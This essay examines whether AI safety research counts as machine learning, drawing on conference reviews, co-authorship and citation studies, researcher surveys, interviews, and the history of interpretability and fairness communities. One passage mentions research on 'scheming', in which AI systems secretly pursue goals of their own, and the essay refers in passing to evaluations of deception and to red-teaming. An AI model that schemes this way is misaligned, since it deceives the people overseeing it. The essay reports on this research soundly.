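Researchers who write benchmark papers often suspect that reviewers mark their papers down for not proposing a new method. An anonymous survey that NeurIPS sent to authors and reviewers in the 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks track, after decisions were out, provides some evidence for this. Of the 851 authors who replied, 58% agreed that new requirements for submitting data had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect, and 25% thought the reviews needed improvement. Complaints from this last group, about 210 people, were that reviewers emphasised new methods over real-world usefulness, took too little part in discussions, and relied on feedback from AI.

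This is what some unhappy authors believed about their reviewers, and it does not show how many of the 210 made that complaint. But it comes from a track intended to free benchmark papers from criteria meant for algorithms. If reviewers applied those criteria even there, changing the rules had not fully changed their habits. The track's new rules for 2026 addressed the complaint directly.

Another weakness is that some reviewers don't look at the data. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers, about 6%, answered the survey, and 11% of those said they had judged the datasets from the papers alone. The true share could be higher, because conscientious reviewers are probably more likely to answer such a survey. A reader often has to look at individual questions to see that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified, for example, found its faults by going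 through the problems one at a time.

A better study would use the reviews themselves. The analyst would record how often reviewers wrote that a paper had "no new method" for every topic, because reviewers may raise this objection against all kinds of papers. She would also have to separate mentioning a lack of novelty from rejecting a paper because of it, since a reviewer can note that a circuit study uses a standard technique and still recommend it. ICLR would be the best source because it publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

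### Who writes with whom

People who consider themselves part of one field usually write papers together, so analysts also use co-authorship to find the boundaries between fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 venues: four general AI and machine learning conferences, five language processing venues, and three conferences on ethics, fairness or security. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to judge whether each matching paper belonged, which left 6,442 papers. They classed the 2,874 that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed.

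Roytburg and Miller then drew a network that links any two authors who have written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of links joined authors from the same group. Random pairing would have put about half the links inside a group, because the groups are roughly the same size. Connections between the groups depend on a few papers and people. They found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of these connections, and that removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of links within a group to 90.7%.

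Roytburg and Miller interpret the 83.1% as meaning that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That is hard to reconcile with another of their results, which is that 51% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers had a mixed record. The explanation seems to lie in how they calculated the figure. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links went to other safety authors, and that 68.2% of ethics authors' links went to other ethics authors. Those shares imply that for every 100 links between safety authors there were about 36 across the divide and 77 between ethics authors, which gives

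(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) ≈ 83.1%.

This matches the published figure and leaves no room for a third group, so the calculation must have either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. The links are far from random, so the divide is real, but many of the people who publish most have worked on both sides.

The divide is also weaker when Roytburg and Miller link papers that share an author. In that network, 71.2% of links joined papers in the same group. Only 46.5% of the links from safety papers went to other safety papers, though this is still more than random pairing would produce.

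None of this shows whether safety researchers are separate from the rest of machine learning, because the filter removed 94% of the papers before the analysis began. Someone who had written two papers on safety and ten on optimisation would appear to write only about safety. Testing for separation would require keeping all 102,329 papers and checking how often safety authors also write about other subjects, and with whom.

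Tao and Varshney studied everyone who had written a machine learning paper on arXiv. They compared work on machine learning and society, which in their scheme includes fairness and interpretability, with other machine learning research. Researchers from underrepresented groups (women, and Black and Hispanic researchers) were more likely than those from overrepresented groups to work on the societal side. Tao and Varshney acknowledge that two genders and a few broad racial categories don't describe people adequately.

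The paper uses this result to explain why people disagree so strongly about who is an insider. "Insider" can mean someone who has experienced what they study, such as a Black researcher who studies racial bias in face recognition, or someone from the groups that have always dominated the field. The same researcher can be an insider in the first sense and an outsider in the second, and colleagues may then dispute whether knowledge from her own experience counts as scientific. If conferences treated societal work as less central to machine learning, they would disproportionately harm groups that are already few in number.

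Interpretability may not belong in this comparison. Tao and Varshney observed in 2021 that interpretability papers were not common at conferences on fairness and accountability, and that most of the research was formal and mathematical. This suggests that interpretability researchers were already working like ordinary machine learning researchers before most of the recent growth in mechanistic work.

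### Who uses interpretability findings

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship because citations are a noisier signal, since a researcher may cite a paper without having learned anything from it. But citations can show whether work reaches people who would never collaborate on it. Marius Mosbach and colleagues used them in *From Insights to Actions* (2024) to test a common criticism of interpretability, that nobody outside the subfield uses its results.

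Mosbach and colleagues built a citation network of more than 185,000 papers. It included every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading language-processing conferences, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. Work on interpretability and analysis was well cited by researchers outside that subfield. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people who work on language processing. Many considered interpretability and analysis work important and used its findings or terms in their own research.

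A close reading of papers gave a more mixed picture. Many new methods came out of interpretability findings, but the most influential papers from outside the subfield tended to cite such findings without being driven by them. Potts could take this as support for his view that the field has been useful, since researchers outside it read the work. It is also consistent with Casper's view, because a paper can be widely read without helping anyone fix a model.

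The study's data ends in 2023, before most of the work on sparse autoencoders. Its category is much wider than mechanistic interpretability and includes analysis of a model's behaviour, some of which other people would call evaluation. People who care about interpretability may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

### How the definition changes the total

Estimates of how much safety research exists depend on what is counted. Analysts can identify papers by venue, employer, keywords or a classifier trained on human judgments, and each method leaves out different work.

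For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expanded an earlier collection of 383 safety papers, most of which had passed peer review. They suspected that it missed recent work, because safety researchers often release results as preprints or blog posts. They added papers from individual researchers and from 35 laboratories and other organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research. After they removed duplicates, the collection held 1,780 papers, more than four and a half times as many as before.

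Roytburg and Miller's keywords give a still larger total over fewer years, though they counted only conference proceedings.

| What the analysts counted as a safety paper | Total |
|---|---|
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier collection, mostly peer-reviewed | 383 |
| The same collection plus papers from selected organisations and people | 1,780 |
| Roytburg and Miller's conference papers that matched only safety keywords | 2,874 |
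| Those papers plus the ones that also matched ethics keywords | 3,483 |

The last total is about 3.4% of the papers Roytburg and Miller collected. Someone arguing that the field neglects safety could quote that figure, or use a narrower definition to get a smaller one.

These definitions also divide the three kinds of work differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted every paper from the two main AI ethics conferences as ethics, 1,770 in all. A red-teaming study would therefore count as ethics if its authors presented it at one of those conferences, and could count as safety if they released it through a laboratory on the list. Roytburg and Miller describe interpretability as a safety topic and transparency as an ethics topic. Both topics concern models that people cannot see into, so a paper's classification might depend on which word its author uses.

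Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety by its aim. None of these methods can reliably apply that definition, because authors may not state their aim in the abstract.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, mainly because these usually lack the standard publication information their method requires. They acknowledge that their choice of sources may have biased the collection. Excluding blog posts is understandable, but it would remove the Google DeepMind team's influential post on sparse autoencoders. The collection also excludes safety work on a single application, such as AI for electrical grids.

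Missing data can make a count misleading even when the definition stays the same. Roytburg and Miller's combined yearly totals for safety and ethics rise from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, then drop to 1,275 in 2025. The 2025 total is incomplete because that year's proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences in the collection, were not yet available, so the drop doesn't indicate a collapse in interest.

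People run into the same difficulty when they classify a short list by hand. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 journal papers invited for presentation at the 2026 conference, 64 of them from TMLR, the journal that does not require novelty. Going by the titles, two are clearly about interpretability. One examines how researchers find circuits, and the other explains the decisions of graph neural networks, which work on data about connections. A reader with a broader definition of interpretability could add several more, such as a paper about the attention heads that link words to parts of an image.

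No title on the list mentions red-teaming. The list includes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. A machine learning journal published it, although it falls outside this report's definition of evaluation because it evaluates companies rather than AI systems.

### Work that leaves no public record

NeurIPS makes a rejected paper public only if its authors agree, and few do. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* has data on 5,275 accepted papers and only 251 rejected ones. About 16,300 main-track submissions were rejected or withdrawn that year, so the public data covers roughly 1.5% of them and would give an acceptance rate of 95%.

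The 251 rejected papers are unlikely to be typical, because authors are more willing to publish a rejection they think was unfair. An analyst searching for the objection "no new method" would learn more from the reviews of accepted papers than from these, but the reviews of accepted papers contain only objections that did not prevent publication.

Papers that nobody submitted leave even less trace, and some safety researchers choose not to submit their work to conferences at all.

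Companies also don't publish all their work, so counts of their publications measure only what they decided to release. A company that published less might be doing less safety research or keeping more of it secret.

These gaps affect the three invented cases unequally. An analyst with the right keywords could find the circuit study on arXiv even if a conference had rejected it. She would see the pre-release evaluation only if the developer had allowed publication, and she would almost certainly never see the red-team log. Counting published papers is therefore likely to overstate interpretability's share of safety work and understate that of red-teaming.

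## What researchers say in surveys, interviews and field studies

The largest surveys of AI researchers find their respondents through publication records, so they miss many people whose work leaves no public record. AI Impacts, a research organisation, emailed authors from leading conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 to ask them about the future of AI, according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

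Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the latest results, published in September 2026, from an AI Impacts survey in which 72% of 1,580 respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 10% replied, and the 1,580 exclude those AI Impacts had invited by mistake.

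According to the survey paper, staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less at such venues than they used to. The sample therefore probably includes too few people who do pre-release evaluation and red-teaming.

### What respondents agreed to

The 72% is hard to interpret without the definition that AI Impacts gives its respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 round, prints it in full. AI safety research is any AI-related research that aims mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than at improving their capabilities. It covers only what goes beyond the safety that capability gains already bring. AI Impacts gave four examples:

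1. making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, in order to improve safety and robustness and not capabilities
2. research on long-term existential risks from AI
3. formal verification for AI, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification
4. policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

The list includes interpretability only if its purpose is safety, much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition does. The examples do not include evaluation or red-teaming, though both could fit the definition.

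The question measures support for safety research and presupposes that it exists. A respondent who regards red-teaming as only testing could ignore it and still answer "much more". Someone who thinks safety research is valuable but belongs in a philosophy department could give the same answer, since the definition covers any research related to AI. The answers also can't show which of the four examples respondents had in mind.

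AI Impacts ran a small experiment on the wording in 2023. Some respondents saw a fifth example, developing methods to identify, measure and mitigate biases in AI models, which is close to evaluation. Among the 1,329 people who answered either version, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.564). Perhaps people respond to the general idea of safety and pay little attention to the list of examples. But one extra example is a small change, and a version that named only red-teaming would have been a better test.

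Victor Zhenyi Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", a sociological term for an idea that several communities can share loosely without agreeing on exactly what it means. In his examples from American policy, a 2022 White House blueprint treated safety as preventing unintended harms such as discrimination, while a Californian bill, SB 1047, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could be safe by one standard and unsafe by the other. Similarly, a specialist in bias and a specialist in existential risk could both tell AI Impacts that they want more safety research, but mean different kinds of research.

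### Why the trend is weaker evidence than it looks

Support for giving safety research more priority has grown since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 35% of respondents in 2016 wanted "more" priority for it and 12% wanted "much more". *2022 ai expert survey results*, a forum post on the next round, gives a slightly higher figure for 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine learning researchers, found more support than in 2016 but cautioned that different definitions might explain the difference.

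| Survey | Share wanting more priority for AI safety |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 47% (49% in the later post) |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 69% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 70% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 72% |

Nearly all the growth came before 2022. The rise from 70% to 72% could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 percentage points even if all 1,580 people in the 2024 sample answered this question.

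Low response rates are a bigger worry than sampling error. Suppose 72% of the people who replied in 2024 wanted more safety research, and they were 10% of those invited. The majority would disappear if fewer than about 48% of the other 90% agreed, since

0.10 × 72% + 0.90 × 48% ≈ 50%.

Non-respondents would have to be about 24 points less favourable than respondents, a large but possible gap. People who care about AI risk may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. A commenter on the 2022 results claimed that there was no good way to measure the bias from details of the invitation, such as the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that its 15% response rate is normal for a large survey of experts, but the respondents may still be atypical.

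### Important, but not necessarily more valuable

Another question in the 2023 round comes closer to asking whether safety belongs to the field. AI Impacts summarised an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. It then asked whether this pointed to an important problem. Of the respondents, 41% answered "very important", and only 13% chose "among the most important problems in the field", the answer that places the problem inside AI. A majority thought the problem was harder than others in AI, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today.

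That helps explain how a researcher can support safety research in a survey and still be unenthusiastic about a safety paper. She may want society to spend more on safety research without wanting it to displace other work at her own conference.

The respondents also doubted that interpretability would soon achieve one of its goals. Only 20% of the 912 who answered thought it more likely than not that users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. AI Impacts defined this as the system correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Potts could use this figure to argue that such a difficult, unsolved problem deserves more research, while Hendrycks could use it to argue that the problem is intractable.

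It is unclear how much most respondents know about the work. Respondents in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rated their own familiarity with AI safety as moderate on average, on a scale from never having heard of it to having worked on it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to core safety concepts. Those who knew least about these concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. The paper suggests that ignorance lowers concern, but low concern could instead cause the ignorance, since people who find the worry implausible have little reason to read about it.

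Whichever is true, the finding fits the NeurIPS chairs' worry that even experienced reviewers may struggle with newer subjects.

### Asking specialists, and asking open questions

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts from industry, academia and civil society to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research, and multiplied the two ratings to score each area's "promise". The highest-scoring areas included evaluations of specific capabilities, such as deception, cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

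Evaluation counts as research in the ranking because the organisers put it on the list, and the experts could only rate how promising it was. Multiplying the ratings for importance and tractability also favours work that people already know how to do. On a hypothetical scale from 1 to 5, an area rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability scores 10, while one rated 4 on both scores 16. Gao's ambitious interpretability might do badly on this measure even if every expert thought it more important than evaluation.

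The two titles of *Expert Survey* also show how loosely people apply the labels. The full paper's title refers to "AI Reliability & Security" and the one on ICML's website to "AI Safety & Security", though both versions describe the same number of experts and research areas.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which 3,718 AI researchers wrote what worried them most about AI in their own words, rather than choosing from a list. Only 3% named existential risk. A larger group named the control or alignment of advanced systems, and a much larger one named how people would use AI outside the laboratory. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, about half the respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Portfolio points out that these results are compatible, because a person can take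 a risk seriously without it being the first thing that comes to mind.

The same caution applies to questions about research. If someone asked machine learning researchers to name the main kinds of research in their field, few might mention red-teaming, but many of the others might agree that it counts if asked directly.

### Interviews

Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers about the arguments for AI safety. Because an interviewer can ask follow-up questions, such interviews can show why a researcher finds an argument unconvincing, which a checkbox answer cannot. They are less informative about whether researchers count safety work as machine learning research, because a researcher might reject an argument about catastrophe and still regard a circuit study as excellent machine learning. In a related project, Gates collected researchers' reactions to writings on safety. One reader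 objected that the project seemed to start from the premise that the arguments were correct and to examine only how to present them.

Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) studied membership of the field more directly in *The benefits of being between (many) fields*. They interviewed 90 academics at research organisations in the US, the UK and Australia that had "AI" in their branding. They describe AI research as a field that moves between many disciplines and sectors, and argue that recognition as an AI researcher can bring material and symbolic rewards.

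This is Gieryn's expansion from the point of view of people adopting the field's label. An academic in statistics or linguistics has a reason to describe her work as AI research when money and attention go to AI. Safety researchers may have the same reason to call their work machine learning. But Berman and colleagues interviewed people who had already joined an organisation with the AI label, so the interviews are better evidence of the label's value to those who have it than of how others fail to get it. Interviewees may also describe their motives more flatteringly than their colleagues would.

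### Two laboratories and two ideas of "real AI"

For *Thinking science with thinking machines*, the sociologist Hoffman (2015) observed two AI laboratories in the same computer science department at an American university from 2004 to 2007, so he could compare what people said about research with what they did. He attended more than 200 meetings, interviewed every member of both laboratories, and collected over a thousand pages of papers, grant proposals and messages. He was interested in the line between basic science, pursued for understanding, and applied science, pursued for use. He paid most attention to moments when the subject came up without his asking.

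One laboratory, which he calls the Deep Reasoning Group, worked on computers that reason by analogy, and federal agencies provided most of its money. The other, the Clever Minds Lab, worked on finding and processing information and had close ties to companies. Members of both wanted to do "real" science. Donald, a researcher in the first group, had previously built AI systems for industry and said "it was a good experience but it wasn't research". For him, real AI meant developing new techniques, not applying familiar ones well. Charles, who helped run the other laboratory, thought academic AI became "hallucinatory" when it lost touch with practical use. He complained that colleagues dismissed any system built for outsiders as applied and therefore unscientific.

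Donald had also worked on a planning project for the US Air Force, funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. He considered it basic research, but the agency's reviewers decided it was too applied and stopped funding it. In Donald's experience, how applied DARPA wanted its research to be kept changing as staff came and went, so the project might have survived under different reviewers.

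Hoffman calls the first group's habit "partitioning", keeping basic and applied work separate and giving priority to the basic. The group's head, Derek, did this partly by controlling when and how the group tested its systems. DARPA wanted numbers, and so did Derek, because they would help him publish, but he refused to write code just for demonstrations. He thought testing too early would narrow the problem, and testing too late would make people suspect the group had built the answers into its systems.

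The test Derek chose resembles a modern benchmark. The group's system had to answer questions from an aptitude test for human engineers, such as which of two acrobats with different poles would find it easier to balance. Derek kept one form of the test in a drawer, and nobody in the group, including him, had looked at it. The system got 70% of the questions right, but only when the people entering the drawings were very familiar with the software. Hoffman remarks that the score may have depended on how well these people had learned to use the system. This is a problem of construct validity, which nobody in the laboratory discussed. The group published the results in well-known venues and counted the project as a success.

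A project to teach schoolchildren about cause and effect went less well. Donald asked whether it was meant to help pupils, teach them a subject or answer a question for education researchers. Derek blamed its difficulties on the programming language and the schools, and said these had nothing to do with the laboratory's intellectual interests. A red team faces similar confusion if its organisers want to use the same five days of attacks both to repair a chatbot and to publish a general finding.

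Hoffman also identified "flipping", in which people treat the same work as basic in one situation and applied in another, and "collapsing", in which they stop drawing the line. He concluded that the distinction does not lie in the work itself. But he rejected the view that it is only propaganda, because people act on it and those actions have consequences, such as Donald losing his grant.

The study covers two laboratories in one department, before today's language models, so it can't show how common partitioning is. The distinction between basic and applied work is also not the same as the one between research and testing. But the study does show that researchers in neighbouring labs with similar training can sincerely hold incompatible ideas of what real AI is, which makes it less surprising that Gao and the DeepMind team disagree about interpretability.

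### A community with its own ways of producing knowledge

Scholars have also studied AI safety through its documents and institutions. Ahmed and colleagues, on whose account Wang draws, argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and related ideas have merged into a single "epistemic community", one with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good.) They describe four places where this happened:

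- Online forums and career advice brought people in and gave them somewhere to discuss ideas.
- Forecasts of AI progress gave them a common picture of the future.
- Research papers, which often circulated on the same forums, turned their concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions paid people to work on questions the community thought important.

Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in her spare time. By then the community has influenced her career and her idea of a good research question, even though nobody had to admit her to the field and no conference reviewer had to approve what she read.

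This account explains how people could come to regard a kind of work as research before universities did, but it doesn't show that the work is bad. Other fields also have shared values, recruitment and prizes, and Ahmed and colleagues can't say how unusual this community is because they deliberately concentrated on it alone. Someone would have to check the community's results to find out whether its values distort them.

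### Why some researchers don't submit their papers

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports on researchers who publish on forums or their employers' websites and never send the work to a conference. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tended to give him three reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

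None of these reasons is that the work isn't research, or even that reviewers would reject it. Two of them are that publishing would take time and bring little benefit. Another is a lack of skill in writing papers, but a person can do a careful experiment without having learned the format and style that reviewers expect. However, Krueger was summarising conversations and did not count how many people gave each reason. People may also say they are busy because they don't want to admit that they fear rejection.

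Others stress speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. NeurIPS took more than four months in 2026. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may see even writing as a waste of time. Reviewers can also be careless. So many academics handed their reviews to ChatGPT that ICML condemned the practice in its ethics policy.

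Speed is a good reason to release results before review, especially for an evaluation of a model that is about to go on sale, but it is a weaker reason never to submit them. A team can post a paper on arXiv and send it to a conference the same week, as most machine learning researchers do. Writing the paper and answering reviewers still takes time, and whether that time is well spent depends on how much the team would learn from the reviewers.

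Some researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and therefore reinvent existing methods. An outside reviewer might have recognised the method and saved the newcomers months. A paper on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, compares research on the subject with attempts some 50 years ago to teach apes language. The paper takes the risk seriously but warns that a small, close-knit group of researchers who already expect dangerous AI may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour.

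According to Transformer, the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, host quick and detailed discussions that are rare in traditional venues. For example, a commenter publicly challenged Gao's case for ambitious interpretability. But commenters choose what to read, so a weak post may get no criticism, whereas a conference has to find reviewers for every paper it does not reject at the outset.

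The AI Alignment Forum also restricts membership. New members must earn the trust of existing ones, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. A university researcher with a strong publication record could find this as unfamiliar as a forum writer finds the format of a NeurIPS paper. Employees edit company websites, and one former OpenAI researcher, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower bar there than claims about its downsides, though this is only one person's experience.

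The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the work it discusses. It criticises the field's dependence on a few donors, including Coefficient Giving, even though this funding might have made the magazine gentler on the field.

Academics have become friendlier towards AI safety research. Krueger recalled that until quite recently most of them considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion, but she says safety is now an extremely popular topic among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

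### Where stated views and written rules part

AI Impacts defines safety research by its aim, while NeurIPS sorts papers by what they contribute and does not require a particular motive. The AI Impacts definition is wider and includes policy research and work on existential risk, much of which takes the form of argument. Respondents who want more safety research are therefore supporting a category that includes work arXiv's peer-review rule may hold back.

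Venues sometimes accept kinds of work that researchers don't usually submit. TMLR would consider a modest circuit study, and NeurIPS invites red-teaming methods. Many of the people who tell Krueger they are too busy could therefore submit their work if they wanted to. Donald had the opposite experience at DARPA, where reviewers overruled his view of his project.

Survey respondents also give up nothing by answering, whereas a reviewer who recommends a safety paper uses up some of a conference's limited space. Even if the 72% answered sincerely, their answers could be a poor guide to how they review papers. A better survey would describe the three invented cases to conference authors and ask separately whether each deserves funding, whether it is research, and whether they would accept it at a machine learning conference. Many might want to fund the red-team exercise but reject a paper about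 it.

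## How earlier disputes over the boundary were settled

AI researchers have argued before about what belongs to their field, and some of those disputes have ended. Four of these were about interpretability in language processing, mechanistic interpretability, fairness, and neural networks, which most AI researchers once considered a dead end but now dominate machine learning. It is usually easier to find out what changed in these disputes than why.

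### Interpretability in language processing

Around 2016, researchers in language processing began publishing focused studies of what neural networks learn about grammar. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), who work in interpretability, report in their history of the field, *Mechanistic?*, that many of these researchers struggled to find an audience. They do not explain why, or say whether reviewers rejected the papers or readers ignored them. One possible reason is that studying an existing network does not produce a better system.

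Language research as a whole also had low standing in machine learning at the time. In an earlier analysis, Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020 cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any of the ACL conferences on language. The field treated vision results as core machine learning and language as just an application. Citations measure attention rather than opinions about what belongs in the field, but the gap is large.

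Interest grew when transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, began to beat other systems on standard language tasks and people wanted to know how they worked. In 2018 researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on analysing such networks, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In 2020 ACL added a track called "Interpretability and Analysis" to its main conference.

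ACL's organisers decided to create the track, and the decision seems to have been easy because the workshop had already shown that people wanted to attend. But the workshop and the track both followed the arrival of transformers, so the track might have been created even without the workshop.

By then researchers were also criticising one another's methods. Some found that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random values than from a trained network's values. Others responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Newcomers later ran into several of the same problems.

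### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Those newcomers came from computer vision and AI safety. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of online articles that began in March 2020. Most interpretability research in machine learning then used saliency maps, which several studies had cast doubt on. Olah has confirmed more than once that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from that work. The name made sense in computer vision, where the approach was new. In 2021 Olah and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, which the BlackboxNLP community had been studying in similar ways for years.

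Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four ways in which people now use the word:

1. Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it gets from input to output.
2. Broad technical: any research that describes a network's internals.
3. Narrow cultural: any research by the community that formed around the term.
4. Broad cultural: any interpretability research, especially on language models.

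The same study can be mechanistic in one sense and not in another, as three invented examples show:

| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ACL regular finds a circuit by switching components off | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A newcomer from the forums trains a probe and reports a correlation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An ACL regular explains a model from its answers alone | No | No | No | Yes |

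Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, which would require a complete causal path from input to output. It would exclude one of the field's best-known findings, induction heads. Given the text "ABABA", these heads match the last "A" to an earlier one and help the model predict the "B" that followed it. A complete account would also have to explain how the model detects the repeating pattern and how it turns the heads' output into a prediction.

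Unlike the other meanings, the narrow cultural meaning depends on who wrote the paper. Jacob Andreas, a language-processing researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social networks. Neel Nanda came close to this view in his popular 2022 guide to the field, where he avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values with values from another run, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that two other groups had applied the method to neural networks in 2020, two years before that paper.

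### The charge of rediscovery

Each community in this dispute fell outside the other's boundary. Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many natural language processing researchers did not know the newer community existed. Popular guides for newcomers often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so they left out most of the older work.

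When the newcomers began submitting to conferences, researchers from the older community publicly accused them of reinventing known methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a 2023 paper on representation engineering as important but objected that it ignored about five years of closely related work. Saphra and Wiegreffe use his complaint as an example of the clash with the mechanistic community, although Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper, presents representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability.

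Saphra and Wiegreffe make a good case that the methods overlap. Researchers in language processing had used probes, studied single neurons and worked on sparse encodings well before the newcomers did. But much of the evidence that people were annoyed comes from social media posts by one side, and Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community. They also credit the newcomers with some advances. For example, earlier researchers had described what individual attention heads did, and the newcomers' work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. Rediscovery also has some value, because a result that two groups reach independently is more likely to be right.

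Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report in *Unboxing the Black Box* that the newer community mainly replied that its detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. They name nobody who made this argument, and their account of the split draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe. They also think the dispute led both sides to re-examine and combine their methods. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda conceded part of the criticism, agreeing that mechanistic researchers had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with the specialised language venues. ACL's policy on preprints, which it has since changed, had put some of them off, so the policy may explain part of what looked like a difference in culture.

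### Money, students and workshops

The newer community also had money and enthusiastic recruits. Charities associated with effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. The MATS mentoring programme brought in people from outside machine learning, and student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that people who had not yet started a doctorate were the most excited about it. Established researchers who wanted students or grants therefore had good reason to adopt the label, and many did so, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe.

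If they are right, the older community adopted the newcomers' name without the newcomers having to join its venues. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, however, wrote a year later that academics had not broadly adopted the term. In one database, they found 23 publications from 2024 that mentioned both "mechanistic interpretability" and machine learning, compared with 960 on "interpretable machine learning". Their search missed forum posts and papers that did similar work under another name, so it measures the label's use better than the amount of work.

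Mechanistic interpretability also gained a regular place at machine learning conferences. ICML hosted a workshop on it in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025, and ICML again in July 2026. The 2026 workshop welcomed papers already accepted at the main ICML conference, papers under review at NeurIPS, and unpublished work, so it was not only for papers the main conference had rejected (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

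Neu and Paquette chose ICML 2026's 44 workshops from 247 proposals without outside reviewers, according to their *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*. Each proposal was read by one of them, who rejected it if its topic was not relevant to ICML's audience or it had other faults. They considered the remaining 70 or so good enough to host, and acknowledge that their final choices partly reflected "our personal taste as scientists". Mechanistic interpretability evidently counted as relevant to machine learning. But the chairs also considered whether to give returning organisers another turn or let a new group run a workshop on the same topic, so organisers accepted one year may not be accepted the next.

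### Fairness research and its own conference

Fairness researchers also began with a workshop, but they later founded their own conference. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in 2014, at the conference now called NeurIPS. The separate conference was first held in New York in 2018. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, later adopted it, and it is now called ACM FAccT.

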